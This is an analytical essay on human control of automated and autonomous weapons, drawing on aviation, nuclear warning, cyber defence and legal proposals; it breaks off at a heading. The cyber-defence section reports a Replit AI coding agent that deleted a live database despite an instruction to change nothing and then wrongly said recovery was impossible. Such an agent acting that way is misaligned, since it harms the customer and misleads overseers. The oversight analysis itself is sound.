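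The coordination between aircraft does not carry over to war, since it depends on compatible equipment and on both crews wanting to avoid each other. But weapon crews, like pilots, need a rule for which instruction takes priority. A crew may receive one instruction from its console and another from a command centre, and seconds before impact is too late to settle which to follow. The rule should not be to follow the machine, as it is for pilots. They can safely obey TCAS because a needless climb or descent of a few hundred feet does very little harm, while a needless shot may kill someone. For attacks on distant targets, it makes more sense to give priority to an instruction to hold fire, whichever source it comes from.

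### Fighters that take over at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost their sense of direction or fixed their attention on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When it detects an imminent crash, it prompts the pilot to act, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. If the pilot does not respond, the system steers the aircraft clear and then hands back control.

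*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) lists three principles for such systems: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The second is why the software waits as long as it can before intervening. Pilots of small aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that go off needlessly, so a system that intervened earlier might save fewer people. Fighters can pull up very hard, which lets the software wait longer. LeClair and colleagues also require that the pilot be able to disconnect the system at once.

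*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a summary by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL helped to develop the system and has an interest in its success, but some of the rescues are hard to dispute. In one, an F-16 pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during training and the system rolled the aircraft upright, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes deserves more caution because it is a projection. Other forces evidently find the record convincing. The US Navy will add the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week, and Israel will fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с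 землей* (2026).

The system is easy to trust because no pilot wants to hit the ground and the ground does not manoeuvre. Avoiding other aircraft is harder. A version that avoids both terrain and other aircraft passed flight tests in 2017, but AFRL reported in 2021 that it could not enter service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions. The terrain-only version depends on satellite navigation, so an enemy who falsified the signal might make the aircraft pull up needlessly or fail to pull up for a hill.

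A weapon could use the same division of labour to call off an attack. A person would choose the target, and software would turn the missile away at the last moment if it detected a friendly signal or a protected building. If the software did this by mistake, the attack would fail. The enemy could imitate the friendly signal to protect itself, and crews would switch the function off if it stopped too many valid attacks, much as pilots disable oversensitive alarms.

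### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and the original version relied on one sensor at a time. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, the pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within a few seconds. This let Boeing treat the fault as less dangerous and accept fewer safeguards against it.

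On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings from the start of the flight. The control column shook to warn of a stall, other warnings appeared, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They survived by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail surface, but only after several minutes and with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

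Boeing then reminded pilots of that procedure. When the same kind of fault struck an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, the crew did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots' responses had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots never faced all the alarms at once. A congressional inquiry found that Boeing knew from a simulator session that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond might lose the aircraft.

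Regulators began letting the aircraft fly again in November 2020, with a design that no longer relied on the slowest crews reacting quickly. The software now compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots must also train for the fault in a simulator.

This lesson applies to weapons almost unchanged. Giving a supervisor eight seconds to veto an attack means predicting how quickly people will respond, and they vary as widely as the drivers in the takeover experiments. If 90% of crews would recognise a particular fault in time, and the fault occurs 20 times across a fleet, the chance that every crew succeeds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Armies should therefore test veto times on ordinary crews who do not know which fault is coming, with every alarm sounding, and should not approve a weapon that is safe only if every crew performs at least as well as the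 average.

### False alarms and the value of waiting

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars did not confirm the attack. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

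Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted a warning of only five, so popular accounts that credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war may overstate his role. Much of the story also comes from his own recollections. But his superiors would have had little time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine may take 10 to 15. Even with 30 minutes, detection, assessment and a call to the leader leave perhaps ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch missiles that nobody can recall.

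The radars helped because they worked differently from the satellites, which look for the heat of a launch. Radars on the ground detect the missile itself once it rises above their horizon. Sunlight on clouds can fool the satellites but not the radars. If each gave a false alarm on one day in 100 and the errors were unrelated, both would do so on the same day only once in 10,000 days. A second source also saved the Americans from a serious mistake on 9 November 1979, when data from a training exercise entered the live system and screens at US command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

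A leader who waits for a second source risks losing the country's missiles on the ground. Let *r* be the probability that the warning is real, *F* the cost of launching by mistake, and *L* the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Waiting is better if:

(1 − *r*) × *F* > *r* × *L*

If the warning has a 10% chance of being real, waiting is the right choice unless *L* is more than nine times *F*. Submarines at sea make *L* much smaller, because they can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed everything on land. The warning is then less urgent, although it is no more accurate.

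The Soviet Union's partly automated Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. If the crew decided to launch, rockets would fly across the country and transmit the order to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a fully automatic version.

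The Soviet Perimeter system gave leaders a reason not to launch on a doubtful warning, since they could count on retaliation later. But it could also have registered an accident as an attack during a crisis, with only a few isolated officers to catch the error. Its secrecy also made it less useful, because an enemy who did not know about it could not take it into account.

Forces in a conventional battle can gain time in much the same way. A ship with decoys and a reliable close-in gun can examine a doubtful track for longer before firing its longer-range missiles, because it is less likely to be sunk if waiting proves to be a mistake. An army with plenty of cheap drones can let one be shot down without shooting back. For a supersonic missile first seen at the horizon, though, the second source has to be available at once, and a second radar picking up the same false echo would not count.

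### Cyber defence and actions that can be undone

Defenders of computer networks face intelligent enemies every day, often at speeds that leave no time to ask a person. *The limits of human oversight at machine speed*, a May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first observed attack on it. The average fell to a month in 2025, then to less than a day in 2026. The piece argues that sending every repair to a human reviewer can give attackers time to exploit the flaw before it is fixed, and that rules should separate reversible actions from irreversible ones.

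An action is reversible if the defender can restore the previous state quickly enough that a mistake does little damage. Isolating one infected laptop from the network is usually reversible, but wiping its disk without a backup or destroying an attacker's equipment in retaliation is not. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how much freedom a machine should have. Other criteria are the severity of a mistake, the time available, whether there is an independent check, and the enemy's ability to manipulate the inputs.

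Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions and bounds that an accountable person authorises beforehand. The machine may carry out those actions at full speed while people watch and audit a sample. For example, it may block a suspicious internet address if the block expires automatically, and it may isolate a working server only if someone has already tested the procedure for restoring it. The machine must wait for approval before taking any action outside the envelope, and does not act if there is no time to get approval.

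Two cases explain the emphasis on testing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to change nothing, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. The customer recovered the data, and Replit separated its test databases from live ones in response.

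Machines can do well when their mistakes are harmless. In the 2025 final of a DARPA contest, systems competed to find and repair software flaws without human help. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organisers and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. This is strong evidence that machines can find flaws unaided, but bad repairs in the contest did not disrupt essential services such as hospitals.

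Ghanem also shows why a second machine may be a poor check on the first. The chance that the first makes an error and the second misses it is the product of their separate failure rates plus a term for how far the failures coincide. If a program makes mistakes in 10% of cases and its checker misses 10% of mistakes in general, undetected mistakes should occur in 1% of cases. If both learned from the same data and the checker misses 40% of that program's mistakes, the figure rises to 4%. Two targeting programs trained on the same pictures could share a blind spot in this way.

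Software can take many reversible steps in a military operation without a person's approval, such as turning a radar towards a track, moving a launcher, waking the crew or sending up a drone that can return. Even these steps can alarm an opponent, who may respond before anyone undoes them. Firing is irreversible, although mistakenly hitting an empty decoy over the sea does far less harm than hitting a car in a town. Under Ghanem's rule, the machine could fire without approval only when there is no time for a review and an independent check on the target exists. Phalanx's tests of speed and course would probably not count as such a check, since a friendly aircraft can pass them.

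### How the systems compare

| System | Safe state | Undoing a mistake | Adversary | Shared rules | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Shut down and cooled | Restart the reactor | Seldom | International standards, national law | Regular simulator training |
| Airliner collision avoidance | Aircraft at different heights | Return to the assigned height | None | Worldwide priority rule | Simulators, occasional real alerts |
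| Auto GCAS | Climbing away from the ground | Pilot takes back control | May falsify navigation signals | None needed | Rare activations |
| Original MCAS | Level flight by hand | Pilot corrects it, if in time | None | Certification rules | None for this fault |
| Nuclear warning | Waiting, if enough forces would survive | Impossible after launch | Yes | Hotlines, advance notice of test launches | Exercises and false alarms |
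| Cyber defence | Isolated machine, working backup | Often possible | Yes | Few between attacker and defender | Daily |
| Ship's missile defence | None while a missile is approaching | Impossible after firing | Yes | Law of war, no shared procedure | Exercises, few real attacks |

Nuclear warning is the closest of these cases to missile defence, but its decision times are about 50 times as long. Cyber defence has an equally active enemy, but defenders use their rules every day and usually discover a bad one within weeks. A naval crew, by contrast, may never face a real missile, or may face its first one with a rule that has worked only in exercises. Commanders can reduce that difference by practising with unannounced faults and false tracks. They can also create something closer to a safe state with armour, decoys and a second layer of defence. But they cannot recall a shot or expect the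 enemy to follow the rule that makes an airliner turn away.

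## Limits set before a weapon is launched

People who have no time to judge each attack can still decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The weapon then acts alone within those mission limits, much as a cyber-defence program acts within Ghanem's action envelope. Deciding beforehand gives the commander time to think and consult a lawyer, but it also means approving attacks on targets that nobody has found yet.

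### The ICRC–SIPRI framework

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and SIPRI, examines what human control requires in practice. An autonomous weapon attacks when something in its surroundings matches its target profile, a set of measurable features such as heat, shape or speed. According to ICRC (2021), the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

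To compensate, Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of control:

- Limits on the weapon restrict its target type, area, duration and effects, and make it stop if something goes wrong.
- Control of the surroundings keeps civilians away, for example with an exclusion zone at sea, or with fences and warning signs on land.
- Supervision lets a person watch the weapon and intervene.

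The first two can work even when an engagement lasts a second. Boulanin and colleagues want both to be stricter when a ship's crew faces many missiles at once. They found no combination that suits every mission. Their general test is whether the user has "reasonable certainty" about what the weapon will do where it will operate.

They also take a position on when an attack begins, which lawyers dispute. In their view, it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. So at launch the commander must be able to foresee the effects of the whole mission. Others hold that an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, which may be hours later, when no commander is making a decision.

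### Twenty drones over four square kilometres

Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers hidden in farmland. The commander sends 20 drones, each able to attack once, into a square with sides of two kilometres for 15 minutes. These figures are illustrative.

The limit on target type determines which objects can trigger an attack. It works best for things that are military by nature and stay that way, such as warships and incoming missiles. It is weaker for a bridge, which may be a lawful target only while an army is using it. The limit can fail because the target profile also fits a harmless object, such as a lorry carrying irrigation pipes that matches the profile for a rocket launcher. It can also fail when the software correctly identifies a launcher, for example if the crew has just surrendered. A narrower profile, which might require a hot engine as well as the right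 shape, reduces the first kind of mistake but misses some launchers, and it does not prevent the second kind.

The area limit protects everyone outside the approved square, and the commander can also exclude places inside it, such as a school. Both limits depend on the drones knowing where they are. If a false satellite signal shifts their calculated position by 500 metres along one side of the square, a quarter of the land they search lies outside it. Excluding a building also depends on the accuracy of the map.

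A mission's area and duration together determine how many civilians it exposes to a possible mistake. Suppose each square kilometre contains ten civilian vehicles at the start, and one more enters every four minutes across each kilometre of the boundary.

| Mission | Vehicles there at the start | Vehicles that arrive | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² for 15 minutes | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 km² for 60 minutes | 40 | 120 | 160 |
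| 1 km² for 15 minutes | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 km² for 60 minutes | 10 | 60 | 70 |

In this example, an hour over the small square exposes as many vehicles as 15 minutes over the large one. However, a time limit does not protect against changes that happen before it expires, even in the second minute, and commanders will be tempted to extend it if the launchers have not yet appeared.

The cap on attacks limits the number of mistakes. Because each drone carries one warhead, the mission can't hit more than 20 wrong objects, even if the software misidentifies everything. The cap doesn't limit the number of deaths. A single accurate strike on a launcher parked beside a bus could kill dozens of people, so the commander also needs to limit the size of the warhead. If another unit sends 20 more drones into the same square, the cap no longer limits the total number of mistakes there.

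The commander also sets conditions for ending the mission early, such as a malfunction, a lost link, or a drone leaving the area. The software can act only on conditions it can detect, so a drone with a false position reading will not detect that it has left the area.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

Suppose tests have shown that 5% of the drones' attacks hit the wrong object. A mission with 20 attacks then produces one mistake on average. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one, but only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. A commander might reasonably ignore that possibility.

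The same 5% error rate could arise in another way. The software might make no mistakes on 19 missions out of 20. On the other mission, the drones might encounter a convoy of lorries carrying irrigation pipes, and every drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher. The average would still be one mistake per mission, and pooled test results would look the same, but one mission in 20 would end with 20 wrong attacks.

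The second pattern is quite plausible because all 20 drones run the same software. The cap is 20 in both cases, so it is a safer basis for the decision than the average. A commander who could not accept 20 wrong attacks should send fewer drones, however good the test results are.

### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders record such decisions in an "advance control directive". The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is concerned with machines that act too fast for a person to follow, too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or in numbers too large to watch. The commander would rehearse the mission in a simulation that slows down a fast engagement or speeds up a long patrol,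 together with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The resulting directive would cover:

1. the machine's capabilities and weaknesses
2. the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
3. the types of mission it may carry out, and their limits
4. the legal obligations that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer
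7. safety procedures
8. what to do with a damaged machine
9. the records it must keep for later review

The list has no separate entry for an expiry date, although the mission limits could include one. This gap is surprising given the record of advance care directives in medicine. These directives appeared in the 1970s to help patients refuse treatments such as tube feeding. Devitt reports that they have been of some use, for example to people with dementia, but cites "a wealth of evidence" that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens.

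Devitt treats this as a serious warning but thinks machines may be easier to plan for, because designers can restrict what they do and a machine will not depart from the agreement. That consistency is also a risk, because a drone without a link will carry out an order that its commander would now cancel, whereas a patient who is still conscious can withdraw a directive after learning something new.

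A more basic difference is that a patient accepts a risk to their own body, while a commander accepts one mainly on behalf of other people. Devitt replies that commanders do have something at stake, because they may face legal blame and lasting moral distress. But the people driving through the four square kilometres still have not consented to the risk.

The most useful part of the analogy is informed consent. A patient's signature means little if the doctors withheld important facts. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information is not fully responsible. Even if nobody misled the commander, consent can become outdated when the facts behind it change. Suppose a commander signs a directive at six in the morning after seeing footage of empty barns, and by noon 200 displaced people have moved into them. A directive could guard against this by listing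 the facts it depends on and when each was last checked, and by lapsing when any check is too old.

Devitt argues that if a use of autonomous weapons is justified, a directive should state why it is justified and who is accountable for it. Devitt does not defend any particular use.

### Meaningful human command

Detailed plans have a poor record in battle. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a rigid phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Many Western armies prefer mission command, in which the commander explains the purpose and the constraints, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, April 2026) proposes extending this approach to machines. It borrows Devitt's term but uses it for an arrangement that gives the machine more freedom to choose its methods.

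The commander first states the intent (the purpose, general method and desired result), along with constraints and acceptable risks. Software must then translate this into a form the machine can use, including a set of basic actions, the limits on them, and rules about who decides what. The machine repeats the order back, and the commander corrects any misunderstanding before the machine sets off. The machine may later divide the mission into parts and delegate some to other machines.

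Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines cannot share mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command. A commander can become confident that a machine is reliable, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. They also think a machine can have a working model of the mission but not a person's understanding of it. Still, they judge that five of six central principles can apply to machines in some form, whereas Bunker in 2020 accepted only one of the six without reservation. Hepworth and colleagues support their view mainly with a fictional story, which can illustrate the idea but can't show that it works.

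The story also contains a problem for weapons, because the machine acts without approval when it can't reach its commander. An uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, with orders to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the decision afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as what a good human subordinate would have done.

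That is probably right for an ambulance. But if the drones over the farmland treated their time limit the same way, they might stay for a sixteenth minute because they had nearly found a launcher, and disapproving of the resulting attack later would not undo it. An order to an armed machine must therefore separate preferences, which the software may weigh against each other, from limits it may never exceed.

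### Limits built into the machine

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November, propose a way to enforce such limits, which they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would turn the mission plan into a legal document that a computer can execute:

1. A planner writes the plan in the usual military format and pairs selected paragraphs with exact rules. Each rule states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and what the machine must report.
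2. An officer approves the plan with a cryptographic signature, which records who set the limits.
3. Before launch, the rules go to a dedicated chip inside the machine.
4. The chip checks each action against the rules and blocks any that break them, with or without a link.
5. The machine's authority lapses at the preset limits. When the link returns, the machine sends back a record of every check and receives any order to stop.

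In the situation described in the ambulance story, this chip would block the detour if the plan made 5% a firm limit. The wounded soldier might die as a result. For drones carrying warheads, a limit that always holds is usually worth that risk.

The design would also let a commander require separate permission from several officers for certain kinds of attack, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. If an update changed the software after its legal review, the system would detect this at the next check and withdraw or reduce its authority. This addresses a weakness in Devitt's proposal, since a commander's approval means little if the software has changed since the commander rehearsed with the machine.

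But the chip can enforce only exact rules, and only with the data it receives. It can check a deadline very reliably, but it can enforce a boundary only if its position data is correct. A rule that permits attacks on rocket launchers depends on the recognition software, so a lorry mislabelled as a launcher would pass the check. No exact rule can settle whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, because someone must weigh lives against a military advantage.

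Blycha and colleagues illustrate the plan with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They list empirical testing as an open question, so nobody yet knows how well the system would work in combat.

### When circumstances change after launch

All of these proposals face the same objection: under the law of war, an attack's legality depends on the situation at the time of the attack. An attacker must do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If 20 drones are flying without supervision, nobody can notice that a target is not military.

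Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone can ensure lawful attacks in most modern combat. They think a person needs to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* likewise argues that earlier decisions cannot replace control during use, and that armed forces may have to run some weapons at human speed. Some experts reply that better software could eventually recognise the relevant changes. Others believe the law requires a person's judgement however good the software becomes. States and experts still dispute how far existing law limits autonomous weapons (SIPRI, 2021).

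Shorter missions leave less time for a change that would make the commander call off the mission. They can keep this risk low where such changes are rare, but it can stay high where they are frequent. If the chance of such a change in open farmland is 1% each minute, the chance of at least one is 45% over an hour, 14% over 15 minutes and about 5% over five minutes. In a street market, where the chance might be 10% each minute, the risk is 41% even for a five-minute mission.

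Elapsed time should also be measured from when someone last looked at the area. If the drones take off ten kilometres away and fly at 100 kilometres an hour, the commander's information is six minutes old when they arrive and 21 minutes old when the mission ends. The six-minute flight raises the chance of a change over the farmland from 14% to 19%.

Commanders can also choose targets whose status rarely changes, such as incoming missiles or an uncrewed radar in the desert, which is unlikely to become a shelter for civilians. A person's status can change in a second, for example if they surrender, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that limits on area and target profile are unlikely to be enough for weapons that attack people. They add that a soldier can decide to spare an enemy whom the law would allow them to kill. A weapon that fires at everything matching its profile cannot make such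 exceptions.

A third reply is to let approval expire and require a person to renew it. The commander could send the drones in four waves of five, checking the results of each before launching the next. If the commander recognised the mistake after the first wave, the mission with the irrigation pipes would end with five wrong attacks instead of 20, and the average would fall from one wrong attack per mission to a quarter of one. Waves help much less when mistakes are independent, because one drone's error then says little about whether the next will make one. Waves also give the remaining launchers time to drive away, and they require someone to be able to see what the first drones hit.

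Renewing approval three times is far less work than supervising every drone. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which says that operating robots safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Twenty drones with one payload each would therefore need 41 people. Few armies would accept that number, especially after one commander directed about a hundred robots at Fort Campbell, although that commander did not have to judge real targets.

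Nobody can renew an approval in the seconds before a missile hits a ship. But limits set in advance are most likely to remain valid on the open sea, where the target is unmistakably military and few civilians are nearby. Circumstances change much more when drones are searching for launchers among farms and villages, and their commanders usually have the minutes needed to check again.

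## Approval, veto and emergency stops during an engagement

After launch, a supervisor with a working link may still be able to stop one attack or the whole weapon. How much that helps depends on what the weapon does while it waits for the supervisor's answer, and on whether anything besides a person can stop it.

### One supervisor under two defaults

As an illustration, suppose that a weapon recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong, and each attack goes ahead unless a supervisor vetoes it. If the supervisor catches 30% of the wrong ones in time and mistakenly stops 1% of the other 980, 14 wrong attacks go ahead and the supervisor stops about 10 right ones.

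Approval and veto defaults give different results only when the supervisor doesn't answer. If the supervisor answers every recommendation but misjudges those 14, an approval default gives the same result, because the supervisor refuses the attacks they would have vetoed and approves the ones they would have let pass.

| Recommendations the supervisor answers | Veto default: wrong attacks made | Veto default: right attacks lost | Approval default: wrong attacks made | Approval default: right attacks lost |
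|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Half | 17 | 5 | 7 | 495 |
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 | 980 |

If a weapon needs approval to attack and its supervisor has no time to respond, it misses 49 correct attacks for each wrong one it avoids. A ship that gave up 49 interceptions to avoid one mistaken shot would probably sink. Drones hunting parked rocket launchers would lose much less, because they could carry out many of the 49 attacks later, once a supervisor was free to review them.

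The first row weakens the case for a supervisor under either default. Adding one raises the number of mistakes from 20 to 24, counting the right attacks that the supervisor stops. This supervisor is worth having only if making a wrong attack is more than about 1.6 times as bad as stopping a right one. That condition is easily met in a town but probably not for a ship under missile attack.

The table also assumes that people judge equally well under both defaults, although one invites reflexive approval and the other inattention.

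### The five-second minimum

Requiring a delay before each attack is one way to get more responses from human supervisors. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as boats and vehicles, but not defences against incoming munitions, such as Trophy and the US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, provided Congress was notified, and the armed services could require a longer delay.

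ARI calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition" and also wants better training and displays. Manufacturers would have to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before winning a contract. In its shorter commentary, ARI admits that the minimum time would put US forces at a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed.

The proposal leaves two gaps that a law would have to close. A rule that only set a delay would not secure the human approval that ARI wants as the normal arrangement, because a weapon could comply by waiting five seconds and then firing by itself. The proposal also does not cover recommendations that arrive together. If 20 appear at once and their five-second delays run at the same time, the supervisor has a quarter of a second for each.

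### Recognition or judgement

ARI bases its minimum largely on studies of drivers of automated cars, and estimates that people gain little further understanding after about seven seconds. One study it cites supports a longer minimum. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and said whether each was faster or slower than their own.

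Their grasp of the layout stopped improving between 7 and 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Five seconds is therefore enough to see roughly where things are, but not to work out how they are all moving, and movement often distinguishes a threat from a friendly aircraft.

Lu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second found 70% of obvious cancers but only 30% of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98% and 74%. If a weapon's mistakes tend to look like real targets, a supervisor faces the same difficulty as a radiologist looking for a subtle cancer.

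ARI takes its upper limit of ten seconds from research on combat identification, in which soldiers did worse when position data was about ten seconds old. That finding is a reason to keep the display up to date, but it doesn't show that ten seconds of thought is too long.

A wartime case recounted by Scharre gives a rough idea of how long a real judgement takes. In April 1999, a US F-15E crew over Serbia was steering a missile by its camera towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said "I'm ditching in this field" and diverted the missile. The decision took up to nine seconds, even though the officer was already alert, knew the mission and had only one target to consider.

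Even with more time, a supervisor may not contribute anything useful. Scharre notes that in chess games with only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play and may introduce errors. But in chess both partners see the same board, whereas a weapon supervisor may have a second source of information.

### Whether the exceptions would swallow the rule

ARI's main example is the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. ARI says the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry says they had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, a five-second minimum would have changed nothing, since the crew lacked information more than time. ARI accepts that the case does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the loss.

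The exclusion for incoming munitions is a bigger problem because it depends on the machine's own identification and fails when that is wrong. When Patriot systems shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the software had reported an incoming missile each time, so both engagements would have been exempt.

Waivers have a different weakness, which is that the commanders who could grant them would be under the most pressure to do so. ARI replies that a waiver at least makes the removal of a human check a deliberate choice that someone has to justify. That is an improvement on a setting that nobody remembers changing. Most of the rule would remain intact if a waiver covered one mission and one type of target and expired when the mission ended, but little would remain if it covered a whole campaign.

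### Controlling the weapon instead of each shot

Some lawyers think that this attention to the moment of firing is misplaced. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should stop using the terms in, on and out of the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, has four objections to them:

- **Unclear boundaries.** A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on it if the loop covers speed alone.
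- **No standard of quality.** A person who is asleep at the switch still counts as being in the loop.
- **Neglect of earlier work.** The terms direct attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the machine.
- **The wrong starting point.** They describe people by their position around a machine, when the machine should be subordinate to people.

In DiNapoli's view, human control is meaningful if a person can understand a system and shape its outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. They need not be able to stop every attack. He compares supervising a drone swarm to making popcorn in a microwave, where a person doesn't control each kernel but can stop the oven when the popcorn starts to burn.

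His second objection is well founded. In the calculation above, the outcome depended on how many recommendations the supervisor answered and how many errors they caught, and the label would not have indicated either. But his own standard does not specify how much shaping is enough. The popcorn comparison also shows a drawback of supervising a whole system. If a weapon attacks every 20 seconds and the supervisor needs a minute to notice that something is wrong, the weapon makes about three more attacks in that time.

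### Taking back a weapon that is already operating

In *Reentering the Loop*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, Jensen and Sharp expect states to field weapons that need no human decisions. They argue that states should build in "reentry" pathways that let a commander override the weapon or switch it off. They doubt that anyone could hold commanders responsible for weapons they had no means to stop.

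Jensen and Sharp leave the engineering open. A workable design might go through these steps:

1. The supervisor sends an authenticated command that overrides the weapon's own program.
2. The weapon starts no new attacks and switches to a safe behaviour, such as circling.
3. It reports its current mode and any shots already in the air.
4. One identified person takes control, and every console shows who that is.
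5. The weapon resumes autonomous attacks only after a new order.

The fourth step matters because confusion over who has control can be dangerous. It contributed to a fatal collision in August 2017. As DiNapoli recounts, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was crossing the busy Singapore Strait with its touchscreen steering in a mode that let other consoles take over. Control passed to another console by accident. The crew became confused, and while they were trying to regain control, the ship turned into the path of a tanker. Ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but US safety investigators found that the design of the steering system had made their errors more likely.

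A supervisor who can intervene still has to judge when to do so. Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate more as machines become more accurate, and they want states to encourage intervention when something unusual lies outside the machine's data. A supervisor has good reason to question the machine when he has information it lacks, such as a flight plan, when conditions differ from those in testing, or when the number of recommendations suddenly jumps. Vague unease is a poor reason to override an accurate machine. In the calculation above, the supervisor intervened about 16 times and was wrong in 10 of them. Suppose he intervened only when a second source contradicted the machine, and so stopped four wrong attacks and one right one. Total mistakes would fall from 24 to 17, fewer than the 20 the machine makes alone.

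Jensen and Sharp also want states to penalise people who override a weapon without justification and make things worse. They would exempt anyone whose decision was reasonable at the time, whatever the result. Even so, a supervisor who expects an inquiry after every override, but not after every attack they allow, will learn not to intervene. A fairer system would examine failures to intervene just as closely.

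Stopping a weapon after it has made an error can still save lives. Scharre argues that Patriot crews in 2003 prevented a long series of errors by halting their batteries, and that a weapon nobody could stop might have kept firing on friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. However, the standby rule introduced after the first friendly aircraft was lost played a part in the loss of the second.

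### A simple monitor for a complex weapon

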